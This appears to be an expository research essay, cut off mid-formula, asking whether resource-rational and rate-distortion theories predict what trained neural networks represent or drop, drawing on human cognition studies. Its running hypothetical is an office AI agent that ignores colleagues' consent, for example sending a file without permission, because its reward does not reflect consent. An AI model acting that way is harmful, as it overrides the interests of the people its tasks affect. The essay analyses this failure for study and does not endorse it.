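# Whether resource-rational pressures predict what learned AI systems represent and forget

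## Resource rationality and how it might apply to trained networks

Resource rationality is the view that a mind makes the best use of its limited computing resources. If so, researchers can derive its representations and errors from its task and its resource limits. Psychologists developed the idea to explain people, but artificial neural networks also have limited memory, data and computation, and their designers know these limits far more exactly than anyone knows the limits of a brain. The same reasoning might therefore predict what a trained network learns to represent, and what it leaves out or later loses.

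An AI agent that books meetings, moves files and sends messages for an office might be trained with a reward for each task it finishes. Consent might matter in only one task in ten thousand, such as when a file belongs to a colleague who has not agreed to share it. A resource-rational argument predicts whether the agent will track consent from how much reward the information is worth. If a mistake about consent reduces reward by one unit, tracking consent is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a unit per task, and almost any feature that helps with everyday scheduling is a better use of the same capacity. If the mistake reduces reward by a thousand units, tracking consent is worth up to a tenth of a unit per task and is probably worth the capacity. If the reward does not account for consent, tracking it is worth nothing to the agent, however much it matters to the people in the office.

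The argument has gaps. The network may have spare capacity, in which case it doesn't have to discard anything. It may have already understood consent well from text before it was trained on office tasks. Or training may have stopped before the rare cases had much effect, in which case the agent ignores consent because it had too little training, not because that is the best use of limited capacity.

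### From bounded rationality to resource-rational analysis

Classical economics assumed that an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wanted to replace this "global rationality" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. His programme became known as bounded rationality. Its best-known strategy is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough.

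In *Is human cognition adaptive?*, the psychologist John Anderson (1991) emphasised the role of the environment in explaining cognition. In his method, rational analysis, the researcher specifies a cognitive system's goals, models the environment it is adapted to, makes minimal assumptions about its computing limits, derives the best behaviour, and compares that with experimental results. Memory, for example, should balance the chance of finding something relevant against the effort of searching for it. Much of how human memory behaves can then be derived from how often different items are needed in the environment, with hardly any theory of the brain.

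Researchers in AI had a different problem. They wanted a standard of rationality that a real machine could meet, and perfect rationality is not one, because working out the best action takes time and the world moves on meanwhile. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, solved this by optimising over programs instead of actions. A bounded-optimal program is

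$$l^{\star} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $L_M$ is the set of programs $M$ can run, $E$ is a set of environments, each with a probability, and $V(l, M, E)$ is the expected utility when $M$ runs program $l$ in those environments. The argmax picks out the program with the highest value. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the agent need not contain any version of it.

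They illustrate bounded optimality with tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters. This program is bounded-optimal even though it plays imperfect chess. A program that searched every possible game to its end would choose perfect moves, but it would run out of time and lose.

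The best program for a machine depends on its time budget. Suppose a machine has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Russell and Subramanian proved that with a known deadline, the best program is the single rule with the highest expected reward among those that finish in time. That is the five-second rule for a six-second deadline and the seven-second rule for an eight-second deadline. Anyone who knows the three rules' running times and expected rewards can calculate in advance when the best choice changes.

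Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, carried bounded optimality back into psychology, with the brain as the machine and the mind as the program. For a single decision, and leaving out the conditions on the averages, their resource-rational heuristic is

$$h^{\star} = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \right)$$

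where $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that brain $B$ can execute, $u$ is the utility of the resulting judgement, and the cost is whatever the same time and mental effort could have earned elsewhere. The analysis has five steps:

1. Describe some aspect of cognition as a problem, together with its ideal solution.
2. Posit a class of algorithms the mind might use to approximate that solution, what they cost to run, and how much extra accuracy is worth.
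3. Find the algorithm in the class that trades accuracy against cost best.
4. Compare its predictions with data.
5. Revise the problem or the assumed limits where the predictions fail, and repeat, or stop once the assumptions are realistic enough.

In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, childhood development and learning have already mostly solved this optimisation, so people do not have to solve it in their heads. Those processes have limits too, so the result is unlikely to be perfect. For an artificial network, training takes their place. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist, pointed to two related difficulties with bounded optimality as a goal for agent design: it is unclear which set of expected problems should define the optimum, and finding the best program is usually intractable even when the set is known.

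Work on AI has since taken up the idea, though often for a different purpose. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes resource rationality as a way to model cognition "whether human or artificial". The AI safety uses it mentions, however, concern the cognitive limits of the people an AI system should serve, which is a separate matter from whether the system's own limits explain what it learns.

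### How networks learn, and how researchers look inside them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each output it receives from an earlier layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum after a simple transformation. The weights are the network's parameters, and large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people understand the hardware these models run on very well but have trouble telling what procedure the parameters implement.

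Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Each training step uses a batch of examples and nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose to shape behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

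*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that rational analysis suits AI because developers specify what a network is optimised for, whereas psychologists have to guess the goals of a human mind. For example, a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference. GPT-4, a 2023 model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. Reasoning from the objective succeeded here, but the prediction did not depend on any limit on memory or computation, so it lends little support to the resource part of resource rationality.

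A network's internal activity is the set of numbers its units output for a given input. A representation is information that this activity carries and that can affect what the network does. To look for one, researchers often train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a fact from the activity, such as whether the colleague has agreed to share the file. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. An agent's activity could accurately encode that the colleague has not agreed, for example, and the agent could still send the file. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether behaviour changes.

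The unit for amounts of information is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you, on average, about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is zero when they are independent. If consent is at issue in one task out of ten thousand, knowing whether it is at issue provides only about 0.0015 bits per task on average, so communicating this rare fact takes few bits on average. But the parameters used to recognise a consent problem take up room in the network all the time, however rarely the problem occurs, so a fact's rarity does not reduce the room needed to store it.

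### The limits on a network and the limits on a brain

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that much of what is distinctive about human thought comes from limits on time, computation, and communication between minds. All three limits are different for machines.

The number of parameters limits how much a network can store, but developers choose that number before training and can choose a larger one for the next network. People can't replace their brains with bigger ones. Developers can also copy a trained network exactly, so it faces no pressure to pass on what it knows by other means. People have to use language and teaching, which Griffiths regards as adaptations to the lack of any direct connection between brains.

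Layer width, the number of units in a layer, limits how much information can pass through it at once. The nearest human counterpart is working memory, which *Less is More* (2025) traces to the brain's tight energy budget. A network can partly trade width for other resources. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), which directly penalizes a network's wiring and dynamics, cites earlier findings that shallow networks can rival deeper ones if they run the same layers repeatedly. An analysis that counts only one resource may therefore misjudge the network's total resources.

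Humans and trained networks differ most in how much data they learn from. A human life offers less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to somebody talking without a break for over 5,000 years. But a network can have plenty of data overall and very little about any one thing. For example, an agent that practises on ten thousand office tasks may meet the consent problem only once.

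A limit on training steps is hard to fit into the theory because it restricts the search for a program, not the program itself. The set $L_M$ contains every program the machine can run, including those that training would never find. Russell and Subramanian bounded the resulting gap for their simple agents. If learning finds rules within $\epsilon$ of the best and estimates their quality to within $\epsilon_q$, then with high probability the finished agent falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. Large networks have no comparable guarantee. Counting the training procedure among the resources, and calling the outcome the best that this procedure could reach, would make every network optimal by definition, so the theory could not be used to predict anything. Scarce data is easier to fit in, since Lieder and Griffiths allow for an optimum relative to the information a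 mind has obtained.

Computation per answer also works differently in people and language models. Thinking for longer has a downside for a person, because the world changes in the meantime. A standard language model runs through all its layers for every token, however easy, and gets extra computation mainly by writing out intermediate steps. Its computation is capped but not penalised, so the bounded-optimal program fits it better than the formula that subtracts a penalty for using resources. This changes if training adds a penalty, such as one on long answers or, through weight decay, on large parameters.

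More memory and computation can change the kind of solution a system finds as well as its quality. Computers can unscramble any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, using a huge lookup table of shortest paths. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. Griffiths uses this comparison to explain why human solutions have so much structure. If the office agent has plentiful memory, it may face little pressure to drop anything, in which case the argument that it will drop consent fails at its first premise.

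### Three tests of prediction

A resource-rational story is easy to tell after the fact. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, observe that Anderson's procedure has no stopping rule: if the predictions are off, iterate. An analyst who may keep adjusting the assumed limits will sooner or later find some under which the network looks optimal. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, ask that a useful theory of human decisions be both accurate and general enough to apply in new settings. For trained networks, the claim that resource rationality predicts what they learn should meet three tests:

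1. It forecasts results outside the data used to fit it, with few fitted numbers.
2. Its forecasts shift correctly when the budget changes.
3. It does better than an explanation from learning dynamics alone, that is, from the path training takes and the order in which it picks things up.

A formula should have few fitted numbers, because with enough of them it can match any set of results. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this standard can be met, at least for small networks. The researchers fitted three numbers across 11 training runs and also predicted behaviour under conditions they had left out of the fit.

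Changing the budget is the more specific check, since only a theory about resources has to predict what happens when resources grow. Griffiths and colleagues describe an agent that decides by drawing random samples of what might happen. As each sample uses more resources, the best strategy shifts from maximising expected utility to choosing each option about as often as it is likely to succeed. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, by Lieder, reports two experiments that confirmed a prediction of this kind in people, whose estimates lean more heavily on an arbitrary starting number when taking time is penalised, and less when errors are. Networks should be much better subjects, because a researcher can train the same design at ten different widths. For the office agent, the theory should predict roughly the width at which consent first appears, and that a heavier penalty for ignoring consent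 lowers that width. Inferring the effective limit from each network after training would not count as a prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, but they obtained the weaker penalty on complexity from the fitted model rather than deriving it from the width.

The comparison with learning dynamics is the hardest of the three because the two explanations often make the same predictions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks that pass through a series of distinct strategies, visible as plateaus in the training loss. A network that stops on an early plateau lacks the later strategies. Networks also tend to learn common features before rare ones, and simple features before complex ones. Both accounts would lead us to expect an agent that ignores consent.

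Experiments can help distinguish whether a network fails to represent consent because it lacks capacity or because it learns consent late. Researchers could train a network of the same size for much longer on the same mix of tasks. Consent should then appear if it was only late, but not if the network had no room for it. Widening the network for a fixed number of steps gives weaker evidence, since a wider network may also learn faster. Researchers could also continue training an agent that already tracks consent. If capacity is scarce, more valuable features should displace consent, whereas late learning alone gives no reason for it to disappear. The two explanations are not always cleanly separable, however. The model of Wurgaft and colleagues treats learning as a rational trade-off, but it assumes two regularities of training: loss falls with more data along a particular curve, and networks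 prefer simple solutions.

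## How people simplify what they represent

Resource rationality makes testable predictions about people when a task gives them more information than they can usefully keep in mind. Psychologists have studied what people leave out when they plan a route, make routine choices or judge risks. The theory's prediction about how well people retain a rare but important fact depends on which mental resources it counts.

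### Leaving obstacles out of a plan

Someone crossing a crowded living room does not need to think about every piece of furniture. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified picture that a planner uses a construal. A construal $c$ is a set of causes and effects that the planner takes into account, such as being blocked by the couch. The planner finds the best plan $\pi_c$ for this simplified world and then carries it out in the real one, where the couch is still in the way even if the planner ignored it. The value of the representation is

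$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan works in the real world and $|c|$ is the number of effects in the construal.

People used arrow keys to steer a dot across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal. Each of the twelve mazes in the first experiment had seven obstacles, all visible. The model subtracts one unit of value for each step and one for each obstacle in the construal, so an obstacle is worth representing only if ignoring it would lengthen the trip by more than one step. For each maze, Ho and colleagues calculated the value of all 128 possible sets of obstacles and used these values to predict the probability that a person would represent each obstacle. They registered the predictions before the experiment.

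After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Among the 161 people analysed, awareness was about 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when the predicted probability was one standard deviation higher. A later experiment tested memory with obstacles that lay far from the best route but still determined which route was best. The obstacles vanished at the first step, so people had to plan ahead. Afterwards, 78 of them saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

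Ho and colleagues tested whether people simply remember whatever they looked at or passed. They showed 88 other people the same patterns while they watched for a red dot, and had 80 more follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. Neither group had to plan. When the analysis controlled for these groups' answers, the model's coefficient for correct recall fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, but its coefficient for awareness fell from 0.175 to 0.054. Looking and moving therefore seem to account for much of what people say they noticed, but little of what they correctly recall.

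Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors, including distance from the path and how often a standard search algorithm would run into each obstacle. For each of nine measures of attention and memory, removing their model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

This is good evidence of prediction with hardly any fitting. It does not test what happens when the budget changes, because the penalty for representing an obstacle was always one unit, and Ho and colleagues leave the effect of time and computing demands to future work. They also do not explain how people find a good construal. Their calculation solves each maze 128 times, which is far more work than planning once with every obstacle included. A neural network could do this work during training, but it would then choose what to represent for a whole range of tasks, whereas people chose afresh for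 every maze.

### Habits as compressed policies

Bits are another measure of the resources a representation requires. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its complexity is the mutual information between situations and actions. A person's policy complexity is zero bits if they always press the same key, and three bits if they press a different key for each of eight equally common signals.

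*Policy compression* is the theory that people give up some reward to keep this number low. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) states the problem as maximising average reward under a capacity limit $C$:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(S;A) \le C$$

Here $P(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs, $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in it, and $Q(s,a)$ is the resulting reward. The optimal policy is

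$$\pi^{\star}(a|s) = \frac{P^{\star}(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} P^{\star}(a')\,e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}, \qquad P^{\star}(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,\pi^{\star}(a|s)$$

$\beta$ sets how much reward counts against information, and it rises with capacity. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) points out that the overall frequency of an action, $P^{\star}(a)$, appears on both sides of the solution, so the policy and the frequencies must be solved for together. A person with ample capacity takes the best action in every situation. As capacity falls to almost none, the person comes to act much the same way in all of them, a pattern that Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) also describe for artificial agents in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*.

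The term $P^{\star}(a)$ works like a habit: it makes an action more likely in every situation if the person often takes it elsewhere. Common situations largely determine these habits, because each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If the best action in a rare situation is one the person seldom takes elsewhere, they are unlikely to choose it unless its reward is much larger than that of the alternatives.

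Suppose a clerk can approve or query each form. Approving a sound form earns 1 unit, querying a flawed form earns 2, and mistakes earn nothing. Let $\beta$ be 2. If half the forms are flawed, the optimal policy queries 99% of the flawed forms but also 15% of the sound ones. If only one form in a hundred is flawed, the optimal policy is to approve everything. At that same flaw rate, raising the reward for querying a flawed form from 2 to 3 makes it optimal to query 79% of the flawed forms.

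The clerk should query forms only if the reward is at least about 2.2 when one form in a hundred is flawed, or about 4.5 when one in ten thousand is. A flaw a hundred times rarer therefore needs only about twice the reward, because an action the clerk seldom takes adds few bits on average. Policy compression penalizes information each time it passes from situation to action, but it does not penalize storing the rule about flawed forms. If storage is the scarce resource, rare cases should fare worse than this calculation suggests.

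Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman (2024) tested the theory in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. People learned which keys to press for different stimuli, and one task varied how often each stimulus appeared. People favoured actions that they used often across situations. This bias grew when they had more to remember and when they had less time, as a theory about limited resources should predict. Models with policy compression generally fitted the choices better than standard reinforcement-learning models did, including one with added working memory.

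Mice behave similarly. In *Policy Complexity Suppresses Dopamine Responses*, Gershman and Lak had mice turn a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right. In some blocks of trials, a correct response to one side earned twice as much water. The mice earned close to the highest average reward possible for their level of policy complexity. Gershman and Lak estimated that complexity from the mice's choices, so the result does not show how much capacity the mice had to spare. This method did not guarantee that the mice would come close to the highest reward, though, because choices with the same complexity could have earned much less.

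### Rare events with high stakes

Stakes matter more directly when a person has to judge a risk by imagining a few possible outcomes. Each outcome $o$ has a probability $p(o)$ and a utility $u(o)$. Someone who imagines outcomes as often as they really happen will usually miss a rare disaster, and will then badly misjudge the action. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu (2018), in *Overrepresentation of extreme events in decision making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, proposed that people instead use utility-weighted sampling. In its simplest form, the probability of imagining an outcome is

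$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o)|$$

The person corrects for the distortion by weighting each imagined outcome by $p(o)/q(o)$. Every weighted sample then contributes an amount of the same size, so the estimate varies as little as possible from one small set of samples to the next.

Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in ten thousand and a utility of −1,000, and every other outcome has a utility of size 1. Someone who imagines ten outcomes, sampled in proportion to their probability, has a 0.1% chance of including the disaster. With utility-weighted sampling, each imagined outcome has a 9% chance of being the disaster, and the chance that at least one of the ten is the disaster rises to 61%.

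On this account, an outcome that is a thousand times rarer gets just as large a share of the samples if its stakes are a thousand times higher. Limited minds should therefore forget only outcomes that are both rare and minor, rather than all rare ones. Because high-stakes outcomes are oversampled, people who judge frequency by what comes to mind will overestimate how common disasters are. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that the same focus on the best and worst cases may explain why people fear flying and play the lottery.

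Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch (2011) isolated the effect of stakes in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* by using gambles with two equally likely outcomes, so neither was rare. People usually avoid risk when an experimenter describes possible gains to them, and seek it when the description is of losses. Ludvig and Spetch found the reverse when people learned the outcomes from experience, as if people gave too much weight to the largest gains and losses.

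*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) reports an experiment that combined rarity and extremeness, and its results are less favourable to the theory. People learned each option's outcomes by trying it, and they chose as if rare outcomes happened less often than they actually did. They neglected a rare outcome less if it was also extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremeness.

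One likely reason is that people had seen too few outcomes. Utility-weighted sampling assumes that a person already knows what could happen and how bad it would be, but someone learning by trial and error may never have seen the rare outcome. The office agent has the same problem if it learns only from reward, because a heavy penalty for ignoring consent can't affect it until it has incurred that penalty.

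In a newer experiment, reported in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* (2025), people sampled rare outcomes disproportionately often when the distribution was skewed. This fits the theory, but the rare outcomes were also at the far end of the range, so either rarity or extremeness could have attracted attention. Letting people draw 20 samples instead of 10 reduced their errors, as most theories would predict.

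### Whether resource rationality can be refuted

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Lieder and Griffiths's account of resource-rational analysis with 25 commentaries, and several commentators doubted that evidence could ever count against it.

Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that analysts can choose whichever resource limit suits them. Researchers count time when they study decisions, storage when they study memory, and effort when they study language, so their explanations may have little in common. Bates, Sims and Jacobs proposed using information capacity as the limit in every case. Dobromir Rahnev gave an example of how adjustable assumptions can make behaviour look rational. People give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states. An analyst could explain this as the best decision based on a distorted sense of the probabilities,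 or as a poor decision based on a more accurate one.

Adam Sanborn and colleagues described a problem this freedom causes. Of three rival explanations of errors in probability judgement, one appeals to noise in the mind, another to limited storage and the third to limited time. Each has a resource-rational justification, so we can't use resource rationality to choose between them.

In their reply, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argued that information capacity doesn't cover every limit, since some limits concern how much computation a mind can do. They also said that their method already requires researchers to measure the limits they assume, or to test them afterwards. But in their original article, they conceded that such measurements are difficult and that refuting a model can be hard in practice. In the reply, they also agreed with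 another commentator, Cvetomir Dimov, that researchers can assume optimality and work backwards to the limits. That may be a good way to discover limits, but the same data can't then show that people make good use of their limited resources.

Later research has been more specific about how much mental effort complexity takes. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) compared several ways in which effort might increase with policy complexity. A quadratic relationship fitted people's behaviour best, meaning that each extra bit of complexity takes more effort than the last. They chose this relationship by its fit, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks. Gershman and Lak found a sign of this effort outside behaviour. In their mice, greater policy complexity suppressed the dopamine response to rewards.

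Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus thought everyday behavior shows that human cognition isn't optimal. People drive drunk and die taking selfies, and parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord. Memory tricks also let ordinary people remember far more than usual, so the brain's hardware alone can't explain why memory is normally so poor.

Lieder and Griffiths answered that a resource-rational strategy is the best on average over all the situations a person meets, so isolated mistakes do not refute the theory. They added that human memory may suit an ancestral environment in which finding one's way mattered more than remembering ten-digit numbers. The point about averages is sound, but the appeal to ancestral environments is weaker because it gives the analyst another assumption to adjust. Researchers who train their own networks are less able to make such adjustments because they know exactly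 what the training data contained.

Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues looked for errors that a shortage of resources should not produce. A 250-gram box lifted alone feels heavier than the same box lifted together with two 30-gram boxes, although adding boxes can only add weight. Lieder and Griffiths replied with a model in which people estimate volume and density separately, combine each estimate with prior expectations, and multiply the results. With the right prior expectations, the model reproduces the illusion. But they built it after the illusion was known, so it shows only that rational inference could produce the effect. Predicting a new illusion from the same expectations would be much stronger evidence.

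Rahnev also complained that the article sometimes treated a research method as a discovery about people. Lieder and Griffiths accepted the distinction. They described optimality as a tool for generating hypotheses and agreed that its successes show that it is useful, not that it is true. On this view, an experiment can refute a particular model, with its stated task, limits and costs, but not resource rationality in general.

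Other commentators thought the theory neglected how minds evolved. Armin Schulz asked why natural selection would favour minds that balance accuracy and effort almost optimally over minds that do so just well enough. Julia Haas and Colin Klein argued that evolution has to build on whatever already exists, and that mental processes compete for shared resources, so the best design for one task may be poor for the brain as a whole. Lieder and Griffiths welcomed both points and defended studying single processes as a starting point.

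Evidence from child development partly supports resource rationality. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin reported that six- and seven-year-olds combine what they have learned with what they see as well as adults do, provided the task is simple enough. Younger children's apparent irrationality in harder tasks may therefore reflect smaller resources. Kimele Persaud and colleagues raised the harder case of a child with little working memory who gets used to searching only among nearby options, and whose memory then grows. The theory does not predict when, or whether, the child will switch to a better strategy. Lieder and Griffiths had already acknowledged that a complete theory must explain how people learn to use their resources well. Until it does, researchers can't use it to distinguish a strategy that suits a person's present limits from one left over from earlier limits. A network that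 gains capacity partway through training would pose the same problem.

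## What a learner with limited capacity should keep, in theory

Rate-distortion theory determines the fewest bits needed to keep errors below a given level. Engineers use it to compress sound and images, and policy compression, described in the previous section, applies it to choosing actions. It also determines exactly what a learner with limited capacity should keep, once someone specifies how bad each possible error is. Whether the learner should keep a rare fact such as consent depends largely on that specification.

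### The fewest bits for a given error

Suppose a system observes $x$, keeps a simplified version $\tilde{x}$, and afterwards has only $\tilde{x}$ to go on. A distortion function $d(x,\tilde{x})$ gives the cost of having $\tilde{x}$ in place of $x$. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, write the rate-distortion function as

$$R(D) = \min_{q}\; I(X;\tilde{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[d(x,\tilde{x})\right] \le D$$

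The encoding $q$ gives the probability of keeping each $\tilde{x}$ after observing $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs, weighted by how often each occurs, and $D$ is the largest average distortion allowed. The mutual information $I(X;\tilde{X})$ is the number of bits the simplified version retains about the original. $R(D)$ is therefore the fewest bits any encoding can retain with an average distortion of at most $D$. The inverse function, $D(R)$, gives the lowest average distortion achievable with $R$ bits.

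Claude Shannon introduced rate-distortion theory in 1959. As *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains, $R(D)$ is convex and never rises as $D$ grows, so the first bits remove the most error and later bits remove less and less. For a normally distributed quantity with squared-error distortion, each extra bit cuts the remaining error to a quarter. The limit $R(D)$ applies to encoding long runs of observations together, so a system that encodes each observation separately will usually need more bits.

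When there are several independent quantities of this kind, the best encoding follows a rule called reverse water-filling, which *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) uses to model consumers with limited attention. Bits go first to the quantities that vary most, and a quantity whose variance is below a cut-off gets none. The cut-off falls as capacity rises. For example, if three quantities have variances of 16, 4 and 1, a single bit goes to the one with variance 16. With three bits, that quantity gets two, the one with variance 4 gets one, and the one with variance 1 gets none. The last quantity gets its first whole bit when there are six bits in total. Scarce capacity therefore makes the best encoding omit some quantities entirely, as well as record the others less precisely.

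The result changes if errors in the smallest quantity count a hundred times as much. That quantity is then treated as though its variance were 100, and a single bit of capacity goes entirely to it. The world and the budget are the same in both cases, so the different result comes only from the change in the distortion function.

### Choosing what is relevant

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek regarded this dependence on the distortion function as the main problem with the theory. The function has to be chosen first, and they wrote that an arbitrary choice of it "is in fact an arbitrary feature selection". In their example, a transcript of speech contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave, so someone who cares only about the words can compress a recording enormously, but someone who wants to identify the speaker needs to keep different features.

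Their solution, the information bottleneck, replaces the distortion function with a second variable $Y$ that defines what is relevant, such as the transcript or the speaker's name. The best encoding minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = I(\tilde{X};X) - \beta\, I(\tilde{X};Y)$$

The first term is the number of bits kept about the observation, and the second is the number of bits those bits provide about $Y$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much a bit about $Y$ counts relative to a bit kept. At $\beta = 0$ the best encoding treats all observations the same, and as $\beta$ grows it draws finer distinctions.

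A distortion function then follows from the mathematics. The cost of replacing $x$ with $\tilde{x}$ is

$$\sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y|\tilde{x})}$$

which measures how much worse the prediction of $Y$ becomes. Two observations that lead to the same prediction can share a code at no cost, however different they look.

This loss depends on probabilities but not on stakes. If $Y$ is whether a penalty follows, knowing about a rare consent problem provides very few bits per task, and the number is the same whether the penalty is one unit or a thousand. A learner that compresses for prediction therefore has much less reason to keep a fact about a rare but serious problem than one that compresses for reward, unless the fact also helps predict something more common.

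The information bottleneck defines a best encoding, but researchers dispute whether real networks approach it. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in 2017 that the bottleneck explains how deep networks learn. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites a 2019 reply by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, who argued that the supporting results were specific to the original experimental setup.

### Models that only need to get values right

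An agent that acts for reward doesn't have to reconstruct its surroundings, so it can often compress information about them further than a recording device could. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) measures distortion as regret, the reward lost by choosing an action from the compressed information. By this measure, an encoding loses nothing if it preserves which action is best. For example, if an office agent always asks the owner before it moves a file, knowing the answer in advance would not change what it does, so its encoding can leave the answer out.

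Many reinforcement-learning agents plan with a model of the environment. The model consists of a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which parts of the environment such a model has to get right. Their answer uses the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead:

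$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $v$ is a function that gives each state a score, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The operator adds the immediate reward to the discounted score of the next state and averages over the possible outcomes. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if the operator gives the same result under both for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. Suppose two models differ only in whether they predict that the corridor lights will be on after a delivery. If no reward or score depends on the lights, the models are value equivalent.

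An agent that has more to evaluate can leave less out of its model. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, 4 suitably independent policies and 10 independent functions are enough to rule out every model except the true one.

They also compared value-equivalent models with models trained in the usual way, to predict the next state. The tasks were a small maze, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited how complex each model could be, then tested the policy the agent learned from it. In the maze and the catching game, the value-equivalent models did better at every level of capacity, with the largest advantage under the tightest limits. This supports the claim that predicting everything is a poor use of a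 small model. But the researchers trained the models specifically for value equivalence and chose the functions themselves, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training arrives at the same solution.

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relaxed the requirement. A model is properly value equivalent if it gives the correct long-run value for each policy in the set, even if its one-step predictions are wrong. Many models usually meet this condition, even when the set contains all policies. An agent that plans perfectly with any model that meets it for all policies will act optimally. One such model of a maze allowed diagonal moves that the real maze did not, but its errors cancelled out, so it gave every policy the right value.

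Grimm and colleagues' third proposition covers features that don't affect reward. Suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy depends only on $x$. A model can then be completely wrong about how $y$ changes without affecting planning. They have in mind features like the background of an image, but the mathematics is the same if $y$ is whether a colleague has consented and the reward doesn't depend on it.

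The guarantee of optimal planning requires the model to give correct values for all deterministic policies, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state. If even one policy is left out, and it is the only optimal one, an agent that plans with the model may choose a worse policy. Real agents train on far fewer policies. The training loss of MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, bounds the error only for the policy the agent is following. Tests of trained MuZero agents have since examined what their models get wrong.

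### Agents too small for a value-equivalent model

Value equivalence identifies what an agent can ignore at no cost, but an agent may be too small to hold everything else. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, used rate-distortion theory to work out what such an agent should give up. They treat the true environment $\mathcal{M}^{\star}$ as the observation to compress and a simpler environment $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}$ as the compressed version. Their distortion function is

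$$d(\mathcal{M}^{\star},\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi,\; v \in \mathcal{V}}\; \sup_{s}\left(\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s) - \widetilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}[v](s)\right)^2$$

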